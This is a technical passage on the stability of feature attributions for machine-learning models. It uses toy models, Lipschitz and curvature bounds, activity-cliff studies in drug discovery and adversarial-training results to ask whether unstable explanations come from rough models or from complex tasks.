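The gradient can change between two inputs by at most the greatest curvature times the distance between them. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) derives the same limit for any path between the inputs, using the path's length as the distance. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same everywhere.

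Ghorbani and colleagues use a simpler approximation: the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian at the first input. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) use the same approximation in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* to conclude that within a radius r, the gradient changes by at most r times the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

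The approximation can fail even for very close inputs. In the rippling model, f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂), the only second derivative that isn't zero everywhere is −10,000 sin(1000x₂). It is zero at the input (1, 0), so the approximation predicts no change in the gradient. But the gradient changes by 20 between (1, 0) and (1, 0.00314), because the curvature between them averages about 6,370 in magnitude. Measuring curvature only at the input would miss this change.

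A change that looks tiny can also cover a large distance. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, and noise of 2.5% of the pixel range in each one moves the image by about 0.025 × √3072 ≈ 1.4, or 55 times the change in a typical value. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that this is partly why explanations of images are so fragile. They illustrate the effect with a model that applies a single curved function to a weighted sum, f = q(w · x). If every pixel moves by ε in the worst direction, the relative change in the gradient is

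ε (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) × q″ / q′

If the weights have a fixed overall length, the sum in brackets can grow with the square root of d, the number of pixels. In this example, though, the gradient changes by the same proportion for every feature, so each feature's share of the credit stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues measure those shares in their experiments, so this model can't show the instability they found, which requires a gradient that can change direction.

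The 2019 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues explains how the gradient's direction can change while the output stays constant. On a hiking map, the steepest way up is at right angles to the contour line. If the line bends sharply, someone who follows it for a few steps stays at the same height, but the steepest direction turns. Similarly, the inputs that share an output form a surface, and the gradient is at right angles to it. They prove that the gradient's direction changes by at most the distance travelled along the surface times the surface's greatest curvature.

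That distance can be much longer than the straight line between the two inputs. In the rippling model, the contour from (1, 0) to (1, 0.00314) moves out by 0.01 and back, so it is more than six times as long as the straight line. The gradient turns by about 169 degrees along the contour.

Many networks have an extreme form of curvature. They use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The resulting function consists of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. Inside a piece the gradient is constant, but it can jump when the input crosses an edge, however small the step. To get a finite limit, Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

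softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

The second derivative of softplus is never more than β/4, so a smaller β gives gentler bends. Using softplus only to compute the explanation, with β around 1, largely recovered the original maps from the manipulated images. This supports the idea that sharp bends were a large part of the problem. But softplus closely approximates a ReLU network only when β is large, so the recovered maps describe a smoother version of the model rather than the model itself.

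### Reducing the curvature of real networks

If high curvature makes explanations unstable, reducing it should make them more stable. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues tested this by training many versions of one network on CIFAR-10. They reduced the curvature with weight decay (which penalises large weights during training), softplus units, and a direct penalty on the Hessian at the training images. They then added noise of 2.5% of the pixel range to all 10,000 test images and compared the explanations before and after.

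The correlation between the two gradient maps averaged 0.32 for the original network and 0.73 for a network trained with all three techniques. For integrated gradients, it rose from 0.53 to 0.82. These averages are over ordinary noise, so unlike the attack results, they don't depend on finding the worst neighbour.

Each technique reduced accuracy when pushed too far, but moderate settings of weight decay and softplus did not. Networks without weight decay never reached 86.5% accuracy, while the best network reached 88%. With moderate weight decay, explanations became more stable and the network became slightly more accurate. This is strong evidence that the disagreement comes from the model, because the explanation method and the task stayed the same and a less erratic network did the task at least as well.

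The experiment has two weaknesses. The noise caused a mild drop in accuracy, so some explanations may have changed because the prediction did. The paper is also about resisting manipulation, but its main tests use random noise, which is a much weaker challenge than a deliberate search for perturbations that change the explanation.

Wang and colleagues did test deliberate attacks. They trained a network with a penalty on the largest eigenvalue of an approximate Hessian, then attacked its explanations of 500 CIFAR-10 images. On nearly every measure, the attacks damaged these explanations less than those of an ordinarily trained network, and the penalty did not significantly reduce accuracy. The results were comparable to those of adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs.

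Another experiment tested whether attacks designed against the gradient also affect other methods. On 200 ImageNet photographs, the distance between the original and altered maps, combined over four strengths of attack, was 0.93 for the gradient, 0.80 for integrated gradients and 0.48 for SmoothGrad. That the attacks also affected methods they weren't designed for suggests a common cause. The model is the obvious candidate, but the cause could also be the gradients that all three methods are built from.

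Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images gave a network cleaner saliency maps, even when the maps were computed with the ordinary gradient. They judged this by eye and did not measure it.

### A weaker condition for SHAP

SHAP compares the model's outputs with different features removed, so its stability depends on how fast those outputs change as the input changes. It doesn't use the model's slope at the input. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) prove this formally in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*.

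They start with pairs of inputs, x and x′, that lie within a distance r of each other. The model is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant L if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for at least a fraction 1 − α of these pairs. A model can therefore meet the condition even if it changes abruptly in a few places, whereas related work by Tan and Tian (2023) classes each model as either robust or not.

Khan and colleagues define a similar property for explanations, which they call astuteness. It is the fraction of nearby pairs for which

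‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ λ ‖x − x′‖

where φ is the attribution and λ is a chosen limit. According to the theorem, SHAP's astuteness is at least 1 − β for

λ = 2 d^(1/p) L

Here d is the number of features and p specifies the type of distance. For ordinary straight-line distance, p = 2, so the limit is 2√d L. The new fraction β is at least as large as α. So if the output changes slowly for most nearby pairs, the SHAP values do too, apart from a factor that depends on the number of features.

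The proof has five steps.

1. The SHAP value of feature i is a weighted average of f(x with S and i kept) − f(x with only S kept), over all sets S that exclude i. Khan and colleagues set the removed features to zero. The weights add up to 1.
2. Subtract the SHAP value for x′ from the one for x, and match the terms that keep the same features. This gives two weighted averages, one of the differences between the inputs with S and i kept, and one with only S kept.
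3. Setting the same features to zero in both inputs can't move the inputs further apart. If the Lipschitz condition also holds for these altered inputs, every difference is at most L ‖x − x′‖.
4. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term. There are two averages, so the SHAP value of any one feature changes by at most 2L ‖x − x′‖.
5. If none of d numbers exceeds a certain size, their combined length is at most d^(1/p) times that size. This gives the limit for the whole attribution.

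Step 3 is the weak point because an analyst would normally estimate L from real inputs, while SHAP also runs the model on artificial ones, such as a loan application with the income set to zero. Khan and colleagues argue that β approaches α if real data rarely contain exact zeros. But they count an altered input as an exception only if the real input it came from was an exception. A model's output could change slowly across real applications but abruptly across those with the income set to zero. The theorem is therefore most convincing when L holds for all possible inputs.

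*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) makes the same assumption and obtains the same limit of 2√d L. Its result covers more ways of removing a feature, and the limit is the same whether one replaces the feature with a baseline value or with values drawn from the rest of the data.

A third option is to fill in the missing features with values that are plausible given the known ones. L then becomes L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible size of a prediction and M is how quickly the plausible values can change as the known features change. When features are strongly correlated, M can be large. Explanations can then be unstable even if the model is smooth, because a slight change in one feature changes which values are plausible for the others.

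Lin and colleagues also show that the factor of 2√d is the same for a family of methods, including SHAP and methods that remove one feature at a time, so switching to another method in the family would not reduce it. They conclude that "attribution robustness in some sense reduces to model robustness".

For SHAP and its relatives, then, the model's output has to change slowly, while for gradient methods the model's gradient has to. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* blurs this difference. One of its theorems states that the local Lipschitz constant of the gradient is of the order of L, the model's own Lipschitz constant. But the proof shows only that

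‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2L / ‖x − x′‖

The right-hand side grows without bound as the two inputs get closer. A small L limits how much the gradient can change in total, but the whole change can happen over an arbitrarily short distance.

### Both limits on the rippling model

The rippling model shows how much the two conditions can differ. Its gradient is (1, 10 cos(1000x₂)), which is never longer than √(1 + 100), so L is about 10.05. With two features, the SHAP values of two inputs can differ by at most 2√2 × 10.05 ≈ 28.4 times the distance between the inputs, while their gradients can differ by up to 10,000 times that distance, the model's greatest curvature. The results for the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.00314) are as follows.

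| Explanation | Largest change the limit allows | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 31.4 | 20 |
| SHAP, with a baseline of zero | 0.09 | 0.00002 |

The gradient has a length of about 10 at both points, so a change of 20 means it reverses direction. The SHAP values are (1, 0), so they can change by at most 9% of their size.

The gap arises because each differentiation multiplies the size of the ripple by 1,000, from 0.01 in the output to 10 in the slope and 10,000 in the curvature. An accuracy test measures only the ripple in the output, while SHAP depends on the slope and the gradient's stability depends on the curvature. So a network can be accurate and have stable SHAP values while its gradients are almost useless.

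SHAP can be stable even when the Lipschitz constant is high. If the ripple were 1,000 times faster, L would be about 10,000, and the limit for this pair of inputs would rise to 89. But the ripple would still change the output by at most 0.01 in either direction, so no SHAP value could change by more than 0.02.

The first steps of Khan and colleagues' proof are useful even when L is unknown. They limit the change in a SHAP value to at most twice the largest difference between the model's outputs on the two inputs with the same features removed. If exact SHAP values differ sharply between two close inputs, the model's outputs must also differ sharply with some set of features removed. An analyst can look for that set and check whether the difference makes sense for the task.

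The theorem doesn't cover every method that removes features. Khan and colleagues point out that LIME often groups tabular values into bins before it explains a prediction. Two inputs on either side of a bin's edge can then get completely different explanations, no matter how close they are or how smooth the model is.

### Experiments with Lipschitz limits

To test their theorem, Khan and colleagues trained three versions of a four-layer network, with no limit, a loose limit and a tight limit on its Lipschitz constant. They explained each version's predictions with SHAP, RISE and CXPlain. RISE averages the network's output over many random maskings of the input, and CXPlain estimates the effect of removing each feature. With the tight limit, the difference between two inputs' explanations stayed within a smaller multiple of the distance between the inputs, consistent with the theorem.

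The tight limit substantially reduced accuracy. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 97.6% with no limit, 96.9% with the loose one and 80.9% with the tight one. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 49.7% to 49.1% and then to 32.8%. A network this inaccurate is a weak example of the benefits of stable explanations. Like the Lipschitz estimate, astuteness uses absolute distances, so a network whose output barely changes with its input would score well.

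Khan and colleagues compared the astuteness they measured with the minimum the theorem guarantees, for several kinds of model and seven datasets. The measured value was always higher, often by a wide margin. For SHAP on a four-layer network trained on handwritten digits, measured astuteness averaged 0.99 over a range of limits, while the theorem guaranteed only 0.47. The theorem also doesn't predict which method will be most stable. The limit for RISE is half that for SHAP, but RISE was consistently less stable in their comparison of the three methods.

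A bigger problem is that the researchers set r, the distance within which two examples counted as nearby, to the median distance between training examples, so about half of all pairs qualified. This gave them enough pairs to measure, but two examples at the median distance are far from identical. The results therefore show how explanations vary across a dataset more than how they differ between near-duplicates, which was the original question.

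Lin and colleagues tested much closer pairs by adding small amounts of noise to each input. They trained networks with increasing weight decay, which tends to lower the Lipschitz constant. One dataset had 4,898 white wines with 11 chemical measurements each, few enough to calculate the SHAP values from all 2,048 sets of features. At every noise level, the SHAP values changed less as weight decay increased. The same happened on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a small part of ImageNet.

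Accuracy barely changed on the first three datasets, although strong weight decay reduced it on the fourth. Lin and colleagues also found similar results using correlations between attributions, which don't depend on the attributions' size, so the improvement can't come only from attributions getting smaller. Together with the moderate settings in Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments, these results suggest that ordinary training leaves networks with some unnecessary roughness.

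### What the task allows

These theorems connect the stability of an explanation to the smoothness of the model and do not involve the target function. They therefore apply equally whether the model is rough by accident or because the task requires it.

In the switching task, the price of a parcel depends on distance if it weighs less than 3 kg and on volume if it weighs more. Suppose two parcels weigh 2.99 and 3.01 kg, and both have distance and volume equal to 5. Setting the volume to zero, as SHAP does when it removes that feature, leaves the lighter parcel's price at 5 but drops the heavier one's to 0. A function with such a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a perfect model of the task, and that model isn't robust by the standards of these papers.

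Suppose someone trained a model for the same task with L limited to 10. For a parcel with a distance of 5 and a volume of 10, the correct price jumps from 5 to 10 at 3 kg. With a slope of at most 10, the model's price would take at least half a kilogram to rise that much. The rise might run from 2.75 to 3.25 kg, and near 3 kg the price would be wrong by about 2.5. The explanations would be more stable and faithful to the model, but the model would get these prices wrong.

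Smoothing the explanation has the same drawback. In the rippling model, SmoothGrad with noise of 0.01 gives almost exactly (1, 0) at both points, which is the correct gradient for the task. But with the same noise in the switching task, about 16% of the noisy copies of a 2.99 kg parcel would weigh more than 3 kg. SmoothGrad would therefore attribute part of the price to volume, even though the price of that parcel depends only on distance. The averaging that removes the ripple also blurs the switch, since the calculation does not distinguish between them.

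Khan and colleagues included a task of this kind, an artificial dataset called Switch in which one feature determines which of the others matter. SHAP's astuteness on it was nearly perfect, at 0.996 or more for both neural networks. But the deciding feature clusters around −3 and +3. If each cluster has the same spread as the other features, a pair from different clusters will usually be further apart than the median distance. The test would then almost exclusively compare inputs from the same cluster, where the same features matter to both.

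Test accuracy can similarly miss errors that affect few inputs. If parcels were spread evenly between 0 and 10 kg, only 5% of them would weigh between 2.75 and 3.25 kg. A model that smoothed over the switch would price the other 95% correctly, so the mistake would barely raise its average error. When a smoother network is as accurate as a rougher one, most of the lost roughness was probably unnecessary, but the network may also have lost a few real abrupt changes.

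## The case that the task is complex

Some tasks contain real abrupt changes, and on those tasks a model whose explanations never change abruptly has missed something. The argument for tracing unstable explanations to the task has three premises:

1. Between some nearly identical inputs, the target function changes abruptly, or the features it depends on do.
2. An accurate model has to reproduce that change.
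3. A faithful explanation reflects what the model does.

A faithful explanation of an accurate model therefore changes abruptly between those inputs. The explanation can be stable there only if the model is less accurate or the explanation less faithful.

The weak point is the step from accuracy to the model's slopes, because a model's outputs can be nearly right while its gradient is badly wrong, as in the rippling model. But accuracy does limit the slope over longer distances. Suppose a model's error never exceeds e while one feature moves across a range of width h. The total rise in its output can then differ from the true rise by at most 2e, so

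|average slope of the model − average slope of the target| ≤ 2e / h

If a model of the switching task predicts every price to within 0.1 for distances from 4 to 6, its average slope for distance over that range must be between 0.9 and 1.1 for a 2.99 kg parcel, whose price depends on distance. For a 3.01 kg parcel, whose price depends on volume, the slope must be between −0.1 and 0.1. Any model this accurate therefore has to stop using distance somewhere between the two weights.

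By the same formula, accuracy barely limits the gradient over short distances. In the rippling model, half a ripple is 0.00314 wide, and over that width an error of 0.01 permits a slope of about 6.4 for a feature that doesn't matter. So accuracy forces the model's broad behaviour to change at 3 kg, but it doesn't stop the gradient from changing everywhere else.

### The decision-tree argument

Zhou and colleagues make the case with a decision tree, a model that sends each input down a series of branches. Their tree first splits inputs on whether the second feature is above or below 3. Suppose two inputs are identical except that this feature is 2.99 in one and 3.01 in the other. They go down different branches, so the tree will probably use different features for each, and correct explanations of the two would then have to differ as well.

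Zhou and colleagues write in their main text that stability can conflict with correctness, but in an appendix they write that the two generally conflict. The example doesn't support this stronger claim. If parcel weights were spread evenly between 0 and 10 kg, only 0.2% of pairs that differ by 0.02 kg would have one parcel on each side of 3 kg. A perfect explanation of the switching task would be stable for the other 99.8% if distance and volume stayed the same.

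The example also concerns the model rather than the task. Trees predict in steps even when the target function has none. Suppose a tree fitted to the simple task y = x₁, for values from 0 to 10, has ten equal steps. It predicts 2.5 for an input of 2.99 and 3.5 for 3.01, so the credit for x₁ jumps by 1 although the true outcome rises by only 0.02. A faithful explanation should report this jump, even though it comes from the tree.

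We can attribute the disagreement to the task only if we know that the target function itself changes at 3. In the switching task, we know this because the courier's tariff changes at 3, so the same split in the tree is correct.

Zhou and colleagues still consider stability useful, because explanations that vary slowly across inputs make it easier to work out how a model behaves in general, whether or not the explanations are correct.

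### Jumps, switches and interactions

People call a task complex for several reasons, which affect explanations differently.

The outcome itself may jump between nearly identical inputs. Suppose a courier charges 1 per unit of distance and adds a surcharge of 5 for parcels of 3 kg or more. Over a distance of 5, a 2.99 kg parcel costs 5 to send and a 3.01 kg parcel costs 10. The gradient is the same for both parcels, because a small change in distance has the same effect on either price and a small change in weight has none. The SHAP explanation does change, because SHAP attributes the whole surcharge to weight.

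The features that matter may also change without any jump in the outcome. Suppose the price equals the distance or the volume, whichever is larger. If distance falls from 5.01 to 4.99 while volume stays at 5, the price barely changes, but its gradient with respect to distance drops from 1 to 0 and its gradient with respect to volume rises from 0 to 1. This price function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a task can satisfy a strict Lipschitz bound and still have a gradient that changes abruptly.

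Features can also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. The simplest case is

y = x₁x₂, with gradient (x₂, x₁)

For example, x₁ could be the change in a currency's exchange rate and x₂ the amount a person holds, which is negative if they owe it. A rise in the rate benefits a holder and costs a debtor, so the effect of x₁ changes sign when x₂ goes from 0.01 to −0.01.

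The change is small, even though it looks like instability. The gradient is the input with its two entries swapped, so it moves exactly as far as the input does, and the ratio used in the Lipschitz estimate is 1 everywhere. Near zero, however, a small change can reverse the gradient's sign. At (0.01, 0.01) and (−0.01, −0.01) the output is the same, 0.0001, but the gradients point in opposite directions. A display that showed positive attributions in one colour and negative ones in another would swap the colours, although each attribution had changed by only 0.02.

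The table compares the three tasks, with a baseline of zero for SHAP.

| Task and pair of inputs | Outcome | Gradient | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surcharge: weight 2.99, then 3.01; distance 5 | 5, then 10 | (0, 1), then (0, 1) | (0, 5), then (5, 5) |
| Larger of distance and volume: (5.01, 5), then (4.99, 5) | 5.01, then 5 | (1, 0), then (0, 1) | (2.51, 2.50), then (2.495, 2.505) |
| Product: (0.01, 0.01), then (−0.01, −0.01) | 0.0001 both times | (0.01, 0.01), then (−0.01, −0.01) | (0.00005, 0.00005) both times |

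The gradient doesn't reflect the surcharge, and SHAP barely reflects the change from distance to volume. So task complexity can explain an unstable attribution only if it is a kind of complexity that the explanation method is sensitive to.

The switching task is also an interaction, because weight determines whether distance counts. That change is abrupt, whereas in the product each feature's influence grows or shrinks gradually with the other.

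Language tasks involve many interactions. Zhou and colleagues studied a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing, where a word's importance should depend on whether the other question also contains it. They compared the attributions of the two copies of each shared word, on a scale where the largest attribution is 1. For 90% of shared words, the two attributions differed by at most 0.07 when the model judged the questions different and at most 0.18 when it judged them the same.

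They suggest that many pairs in the first group are completely unrelated, so no single word makes much difference, while a match depends on all parts of both questions together. This fits the idea that interactions in the task make attributions less predictable. But the explanations came from LIME, whose sampling noise could also make attributions less predictable. The comparison is also between two copies of a word rather than two nearly identical inputs.

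### Activity cliffs in chemistry

Drug discovery offers a real task with abrupt changes measured in the laboratory. Chemists normally expect molecules with similar structures to have similar effects, but some pairs of very similar molecules, called activity cliffs, differ greatly in potency. *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?* reports that changing a single atom can alter how strongly a molecule binds to its target by a factor of 10, 100 or even 1,000.

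The largest set of cliffs discussed here comes from van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*. They collected potency data on a total of 48,707 molecules for 30 protein targets. Two molecules formed a cliff if they were more than 90% similar by at least one of three measures and their potencies differed at least tenfold (one log unit). The measures compared the substructures of the whole molecules, their central scaffolds, and the text strings that represent them.

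Cliffs were common, with 7% to 52% of the molecules belonging to at least one, depending on the target. These percentages also depend on how a cliff is defined. Van Tilborg and colleagues note that no definition is widely accepted, and that another popular way of matching molecules would have nearly doubled the number of cliff compounds. *Interpretation of Ligand-Based Activity Cliff Prediction Models* describes a stricter convention, in which the molecules differ at a single site and their potencies generally differ by more than a hundredfold.

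Van Tilborg and colleagues then trained 24 kinds of model on each target, 720 models in all, and compared their errors on cliff compounds with their errors on all test molecules. All the methods tended to do worse on the cliff compounds. Deep networks that learned directly from a molecule's structure generally did worse than simpler models given a ready-made list of its substructures. For the method that did best on average, the extra error on cliff compounds was only 0.094 log units, but it reached 0.39 on one target.

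Models can have a small average gap without reproducing the cliffs. The researchers scored each molecule separately, not the difference within each pair, so a model can do fairly well on one side of a cliff by getting the other side wrong. If two molecules have potencies of 6 and 8 log units, a model that predicts 7 for both is wrong by a factor of ten each time. Its explanations for the two could be almost identical and perfectly faithful, but useless to a chemist who wants to know what caused the hundredfold difference.

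*Activity Cliff-Informed Contrastive Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* compares a molecule with two others, one similar in structure and one similar in activity. A network trained in the ordinary way represents the first molecule as closer to the structurally similar one, despite their different activities, which makes those activities hard to predict correctly.

An accurate model's output must change across a cliff, where nearly identical inputs have very different correct outputs, but real models are often inaccurate there. A stable explanation across a known cliff is therefore a warning sign that the model may be wrong about at least one of the inputs.

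### Noise and difficulty

Two nearly identical inputs can also have different recorded outcomes because one of the records is wrong. If a clerk mistypes the price of a parcel, the data contain a jump that isn't in the tariff. A model that reproduces the jump has memorised a mistake, so its unstable explanation results from a flaw in the model rather than from the task, even though the model fits the data.

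Measurement noise is a serious concern with activity cliffs. Van Tilborg and colleagues removed a molecule if its repeated measurements had a standard deviation above one log unit, which is also the smallest difference that counts as a cliff. Molecules whose measurements varied less than that stayed in the data, and the researchers could not check molecules measured only once this way. If every recorded potency had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 log units, two similar molecules with the same true potency would look like a cliff about 16% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that public data may contain noise they could not detect, and hope for tests on more uniform measurements.

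A stricter threshold gives better protection. With the same errors, the chance of a false hundredfold difference is about 0.5%.

A target function can also be hard to learn without being abrupt, for example if it is smooth but depends on hundreds of features and there are few examples. The switching task is abrupt but easy for a decision tree with enough data. Van Tilborg and colleagues found no relationship between the share of cliff compounds in a dataset and how well models performed on it, except that the two error scores naturally converge when most molecules are cliff compounds. So a high error rate is poor evidence that a target function changes abruptly.

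### Whether attributions follow the cliffs

If the case for task complexity is right, attributions for the two molecules in a cliff should differ, and the difference should identify the atoms that caused the change in potency. Jiménez-Luna, Skalic and Weskamp (2021) tested this in *Benchmarking molecular feature attribution methods with activity cliffs*. They found the largest substructure that two molecules share and assumed that the remaining atoms caused the difference in potency. Those atoms should therefore count towards potency in the more potent molecule and against it in the weaker one.

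This gives every unshared atom a correct sign, but the sign depends on the comparison. If a molecule has a potency of 7.5 log units, its unshared atoms should be positive when it is paired with a molecule at 6 and negative when it is paired with one at 9. Such conflicts are likely to be common, since each cliff compound in van Tilborg and colleagues' data had 2.7 partners on average.

Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna (2023), in *Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks*, therefore rely mainly on a score called global direction, which avoids the problem by comparing the two molecules directly. A pair counts as correct if

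sign(mean attribution of A's unshared atoms − mean attribution of B's unshared atoms) = sign(potency of A − potency of B)

Random attributions would get about half the pairs right.

In the original test, Jiménez-Luna and colleagues found that older kinds of model tended to give better attributions than deep networks, but no attribution method consistently generalised well to new examples. Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021) similarly found in *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* that popular attribution methods were good at finding regular substructures in molecules but poor at identifying cliffs in realistic data.

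Amara and colleagues tried to improve graph neural networks, which treat atoms as points and chemical bonds as links between them. They used 350 protein targets and pairs of molecules that shared at least half their structure. During training, they penalized the network when it could not predict the difference in potency from the unshared atoms alone. Global direction improved for 60% to 66% of the targets, depending on the attribution method. Average prediction error also rose from 0.34 to 0.47 log units, though errors varied widely between targets. A random forest, explained by altering one atom at a time and recording how the prediction changed, still gave the best attributions.

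Scores stayed fairly steady until the two molecules shared about 85–90% of their structure, then fell for every method. So attributions were least reliable for the most nearly identical pairs, which matter most for the question of instability.

*ACES-GNN* shows more directly what goes wrong. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) used van Tilborg and colleagues' 30 targets and examined three pairs of molecules in detail. For two of the pairs, an ordinary graph network's explanations were too stable, giving most parts of the molecules very similar attributions and missing the parts that caused the difference in potency.

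Chen and colleagues then trained the network on its explanations as well as its predictions. For each cliff in the training data, one penalty applied if the attributions of the unshared atoms had the wrong direction, and another pushed the attributions of the shared atoms towards zero. On new molecules, global direction improved for 28 of the 30 targets, and the improvement was statistically significant for 18. Large prediction errors on cliff compounds also became less common, although the average absolute error did not improve significantly.

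Across the 30 targets, networks that improved more in their predictions on cliff compounds also tended to improve more in their explanations, with a correlation of 0.56. One would expect this if an accurate model of a cliff needs different explanations on either side. The evidence is only moderate, because Chen and colleagues trained the network on the same property that global direction measures. They also point out that the unshared atoms are only a stand-in for the true cause of the difference.

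That stand-in works badly when features interact. Suppose a molecule is active only if it has both a certain core and an acid group, so that activity = core × acid, with each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. For a molecule with the core, SHAP with a baseline of zero attributes 0.5 to the core if the acid group is present and 0 if it is absent. The same core therefore contributes differently in the two molecules, and a penalty that pushed its attribution towards zero in both would hide this.

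A possible example comes from a study of antibiotics, *Framework for evaluating explainable AI in antimicrobial drug discovery* (Onawole, Blaskovich and Zuegg, 2026). The researchers collected 300 pairs of similar molecules in which only one molecule was active against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. They compared a random forest explained with SHAP, a network that reads molecules as text, and a graph network. In one pair, the active molecule has a carboxylic acid where the other has an oxime, which lacks the negative charge needed to bind to the target. All three models classified both molecules correctly, but the random forest's attribution for the core went from +0.182 to −0.098.

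Onawole and colleagues argue that a core should ideally receive similar attributions in both molecules, since its structure is the same. That ideal is wrong if the core works only together with the acid. In this case, though, a simpler reason for the reversal lies in the explanation method. The software that divided the molecules into fragments could not separate the acid or the oxime from the core, so the core's score included the group that had changed.

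People can also use the term "cliff" loosely, as with this pair. The active molecule stopped bacterial growth at 64 µg/mL, the study's cut-off for activity, and the inactive one failed to do so at 100 µg/mL. Their potencies differ by a factor of at least 1.6, but the data don't show a difference close to tenfold.

Across all pairs, the random forest scored the core higher in the active molecule 92% of the time, compared with 75% for the text network and 69% for the graph network. The models were much closer on another measure, the share of pairs in which some fragment found only in the inactive molecule had a negative score. That share was 77% to 81% overall, but only 50% to 59% for penicillin-like molecules. The models did poorly on the same classes of antibiotic, which suggests that some of the trouble comes from the chemistry or from the way the software divides the molecules.

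All these studies choose pairs with different outcomes, so they can test whether an explanation reflects a jump in potency, but not whether it should change when two molecules have the same potency for different reasons. Two parcels on either side of 3 kg can likewise have the same price for different reasons.

### Objections

The rippling model is unstable on a simple task, and a model can be just as unstable on the simple parts of a complex one. If we add the same ripple, 0.01 sin(1000x₂), where x₂ is the distance, to a perfect model of the switching task, the slope for distance for 1 kg parcels swings between 11 and −9 whenever the distance changes by about 0.003. The slope should always be 1 for these parcels, which are far from the switch, so the change in the tariff at 3 kg does not justify this instability.

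Defenders of the task-complexity view might reply that a model flexible enough to learn an abrupt change in output will inevitably learn some small fluctuations that the task doesn't require. That may be true of certain networks, but it is a claim about how people build and train models. The weight-decay experiments on images showed that a network can lose much of its roughness without losing accuracy. So a complex task at most makes it harder to train a smooth model, and the fluctuations still come from the model.

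Another objection is that the two inputs may not have been similar in the first place. Removing a decimal point from a scanned invoice changes only a few pixels, but it turns 1.50 into 150. Because the two images mean different things, nobody should expect their explanations to match. Likewise, two molecules can share nearly all their atoms while only one carries the charge that the protein responds to. If chemists measured similarity by charge, many activity cliffs might disappear.

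This objection changes the description more than the conclusion, because the explanations ought to differ whether we say that the task changes abruptly or that the inputs were not really alike. But it does mean that a task is abrupt only relative to a way of measuring distance. Changing the units alone can change the apparent steepness, since 2.99 and 3.01 kg are 0.02 apart in kilograms and 20 apart in grams.

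How the data describe each input also matters. Van Tilborg and colleagues removed an average of nearly 10% of the molecules for each target because their text strings differed but their lists of substructures were identical. They did this to avoid errors in how the data recorded the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms. If two such molecules really had different potencies, a model given only the lists could not tell them apart, and the difference would look like noise.

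The most damaging objection is that task complexity can be used to excuse any bad model. When two nearly identical inputs get conflicting attributions, one can always suppose that the target function changes between those inputs. If the only evidence for that change is that the model's behaviour changes there, the argument is circular, and it would also excuse a model that had memorised every error in its training data.

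The claim therefore needs evidence about the task that doesn't come from the model, either from a measure of the data's complexity or from direct experiment. In the courier example, sending a 2.99 kg parcel and a 3.01 kg parcel one unit further than before, with everything else unchanged, could test this. If the price rises for the lighter parcel but not for the heavier one, the courier's pricing really does switch between those weights.

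## Comparing different models trained for the same task

Suppose an analyst trains several models to predict the courier's prices. Every accurate model has to switch from distance to volume at 3 kg, so explanations of a 2.99 kg parcel and a 3.01 kg parcel will differ whichever model the analyst uses. But if one network learned a ripple, another need not have the same one. Comparing models trained for the same task can therefore help separate the effects of task complexity from those of poor model robustness.

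If even one equally accurate model gives the two inputs similar explanations, the task did not require the disagreement. If every model tested gives conflicting explanations, the task is a likely cause, but someone might still train an accurate model without the conflict. The models also have to be equally accurate near the two inputs, not just on average.

### Training a smoother model

One way to vary the model is to make it smoother. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, did this on CIFAR-10 with a form of adversarial training called TRADES. It trains a network to reduce

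classification error + α × (difference between the outputs for an image and for its attacked copy)

where the attacked copy contains small changes designed to make the network misclassify it. A larger α makes the network's output steadier.

They then attacked the explanations with the method Dombrowski and colleagues had used to make the explanation for a photo of a dog look like the one for a photo of a cat. They measured robustness as the distance remaining between the manipulated explanation and its target, averaged over 22,350 pairs of images, so a higher score means a less successful attack. The table shows four of their seven networks, and the last column is calculated from the two distances.

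| α | Accuracy | Accuracy on attacked images | Distance to target before the attack | Distance after it (the score) | Share of the distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 75.6% | 23.6% | 16.6 | 10.6 | 36% |
| 2 | 69.6% | 31.8% | 17.3 | 11.0 | 37% |
| 10 | 60.3% | 34.9% | 18.6 | 11.6 | 38% |

The score rose from 6.2 to 11.6, but accuracy fell from 79.1% to 60.3%, which makes the result ambiguous. A network that misclassifies about 19 more images in every hundred has lost some distinctions the task requires. Its explanations may be harder to manipulate because training removed accidental roughness, because the network no longer responds to real detail, or both. Khan and colleagues' most tightly limited networks had the same problem.

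The smallest amount of adversarial training, raising α from 0 to 0.5, produced more than 80% of the improvement in the score and lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points. Larger values of α lowered accuracy by another 15 points but improved the score only slightly more.

But the score may not measure stability. Before the attack, the explanations of different images were much further apart in the adversarially trained networks than in the others, and the attack closed a similar share of the distance in every network. Chen, Huang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to this larger starting distance.

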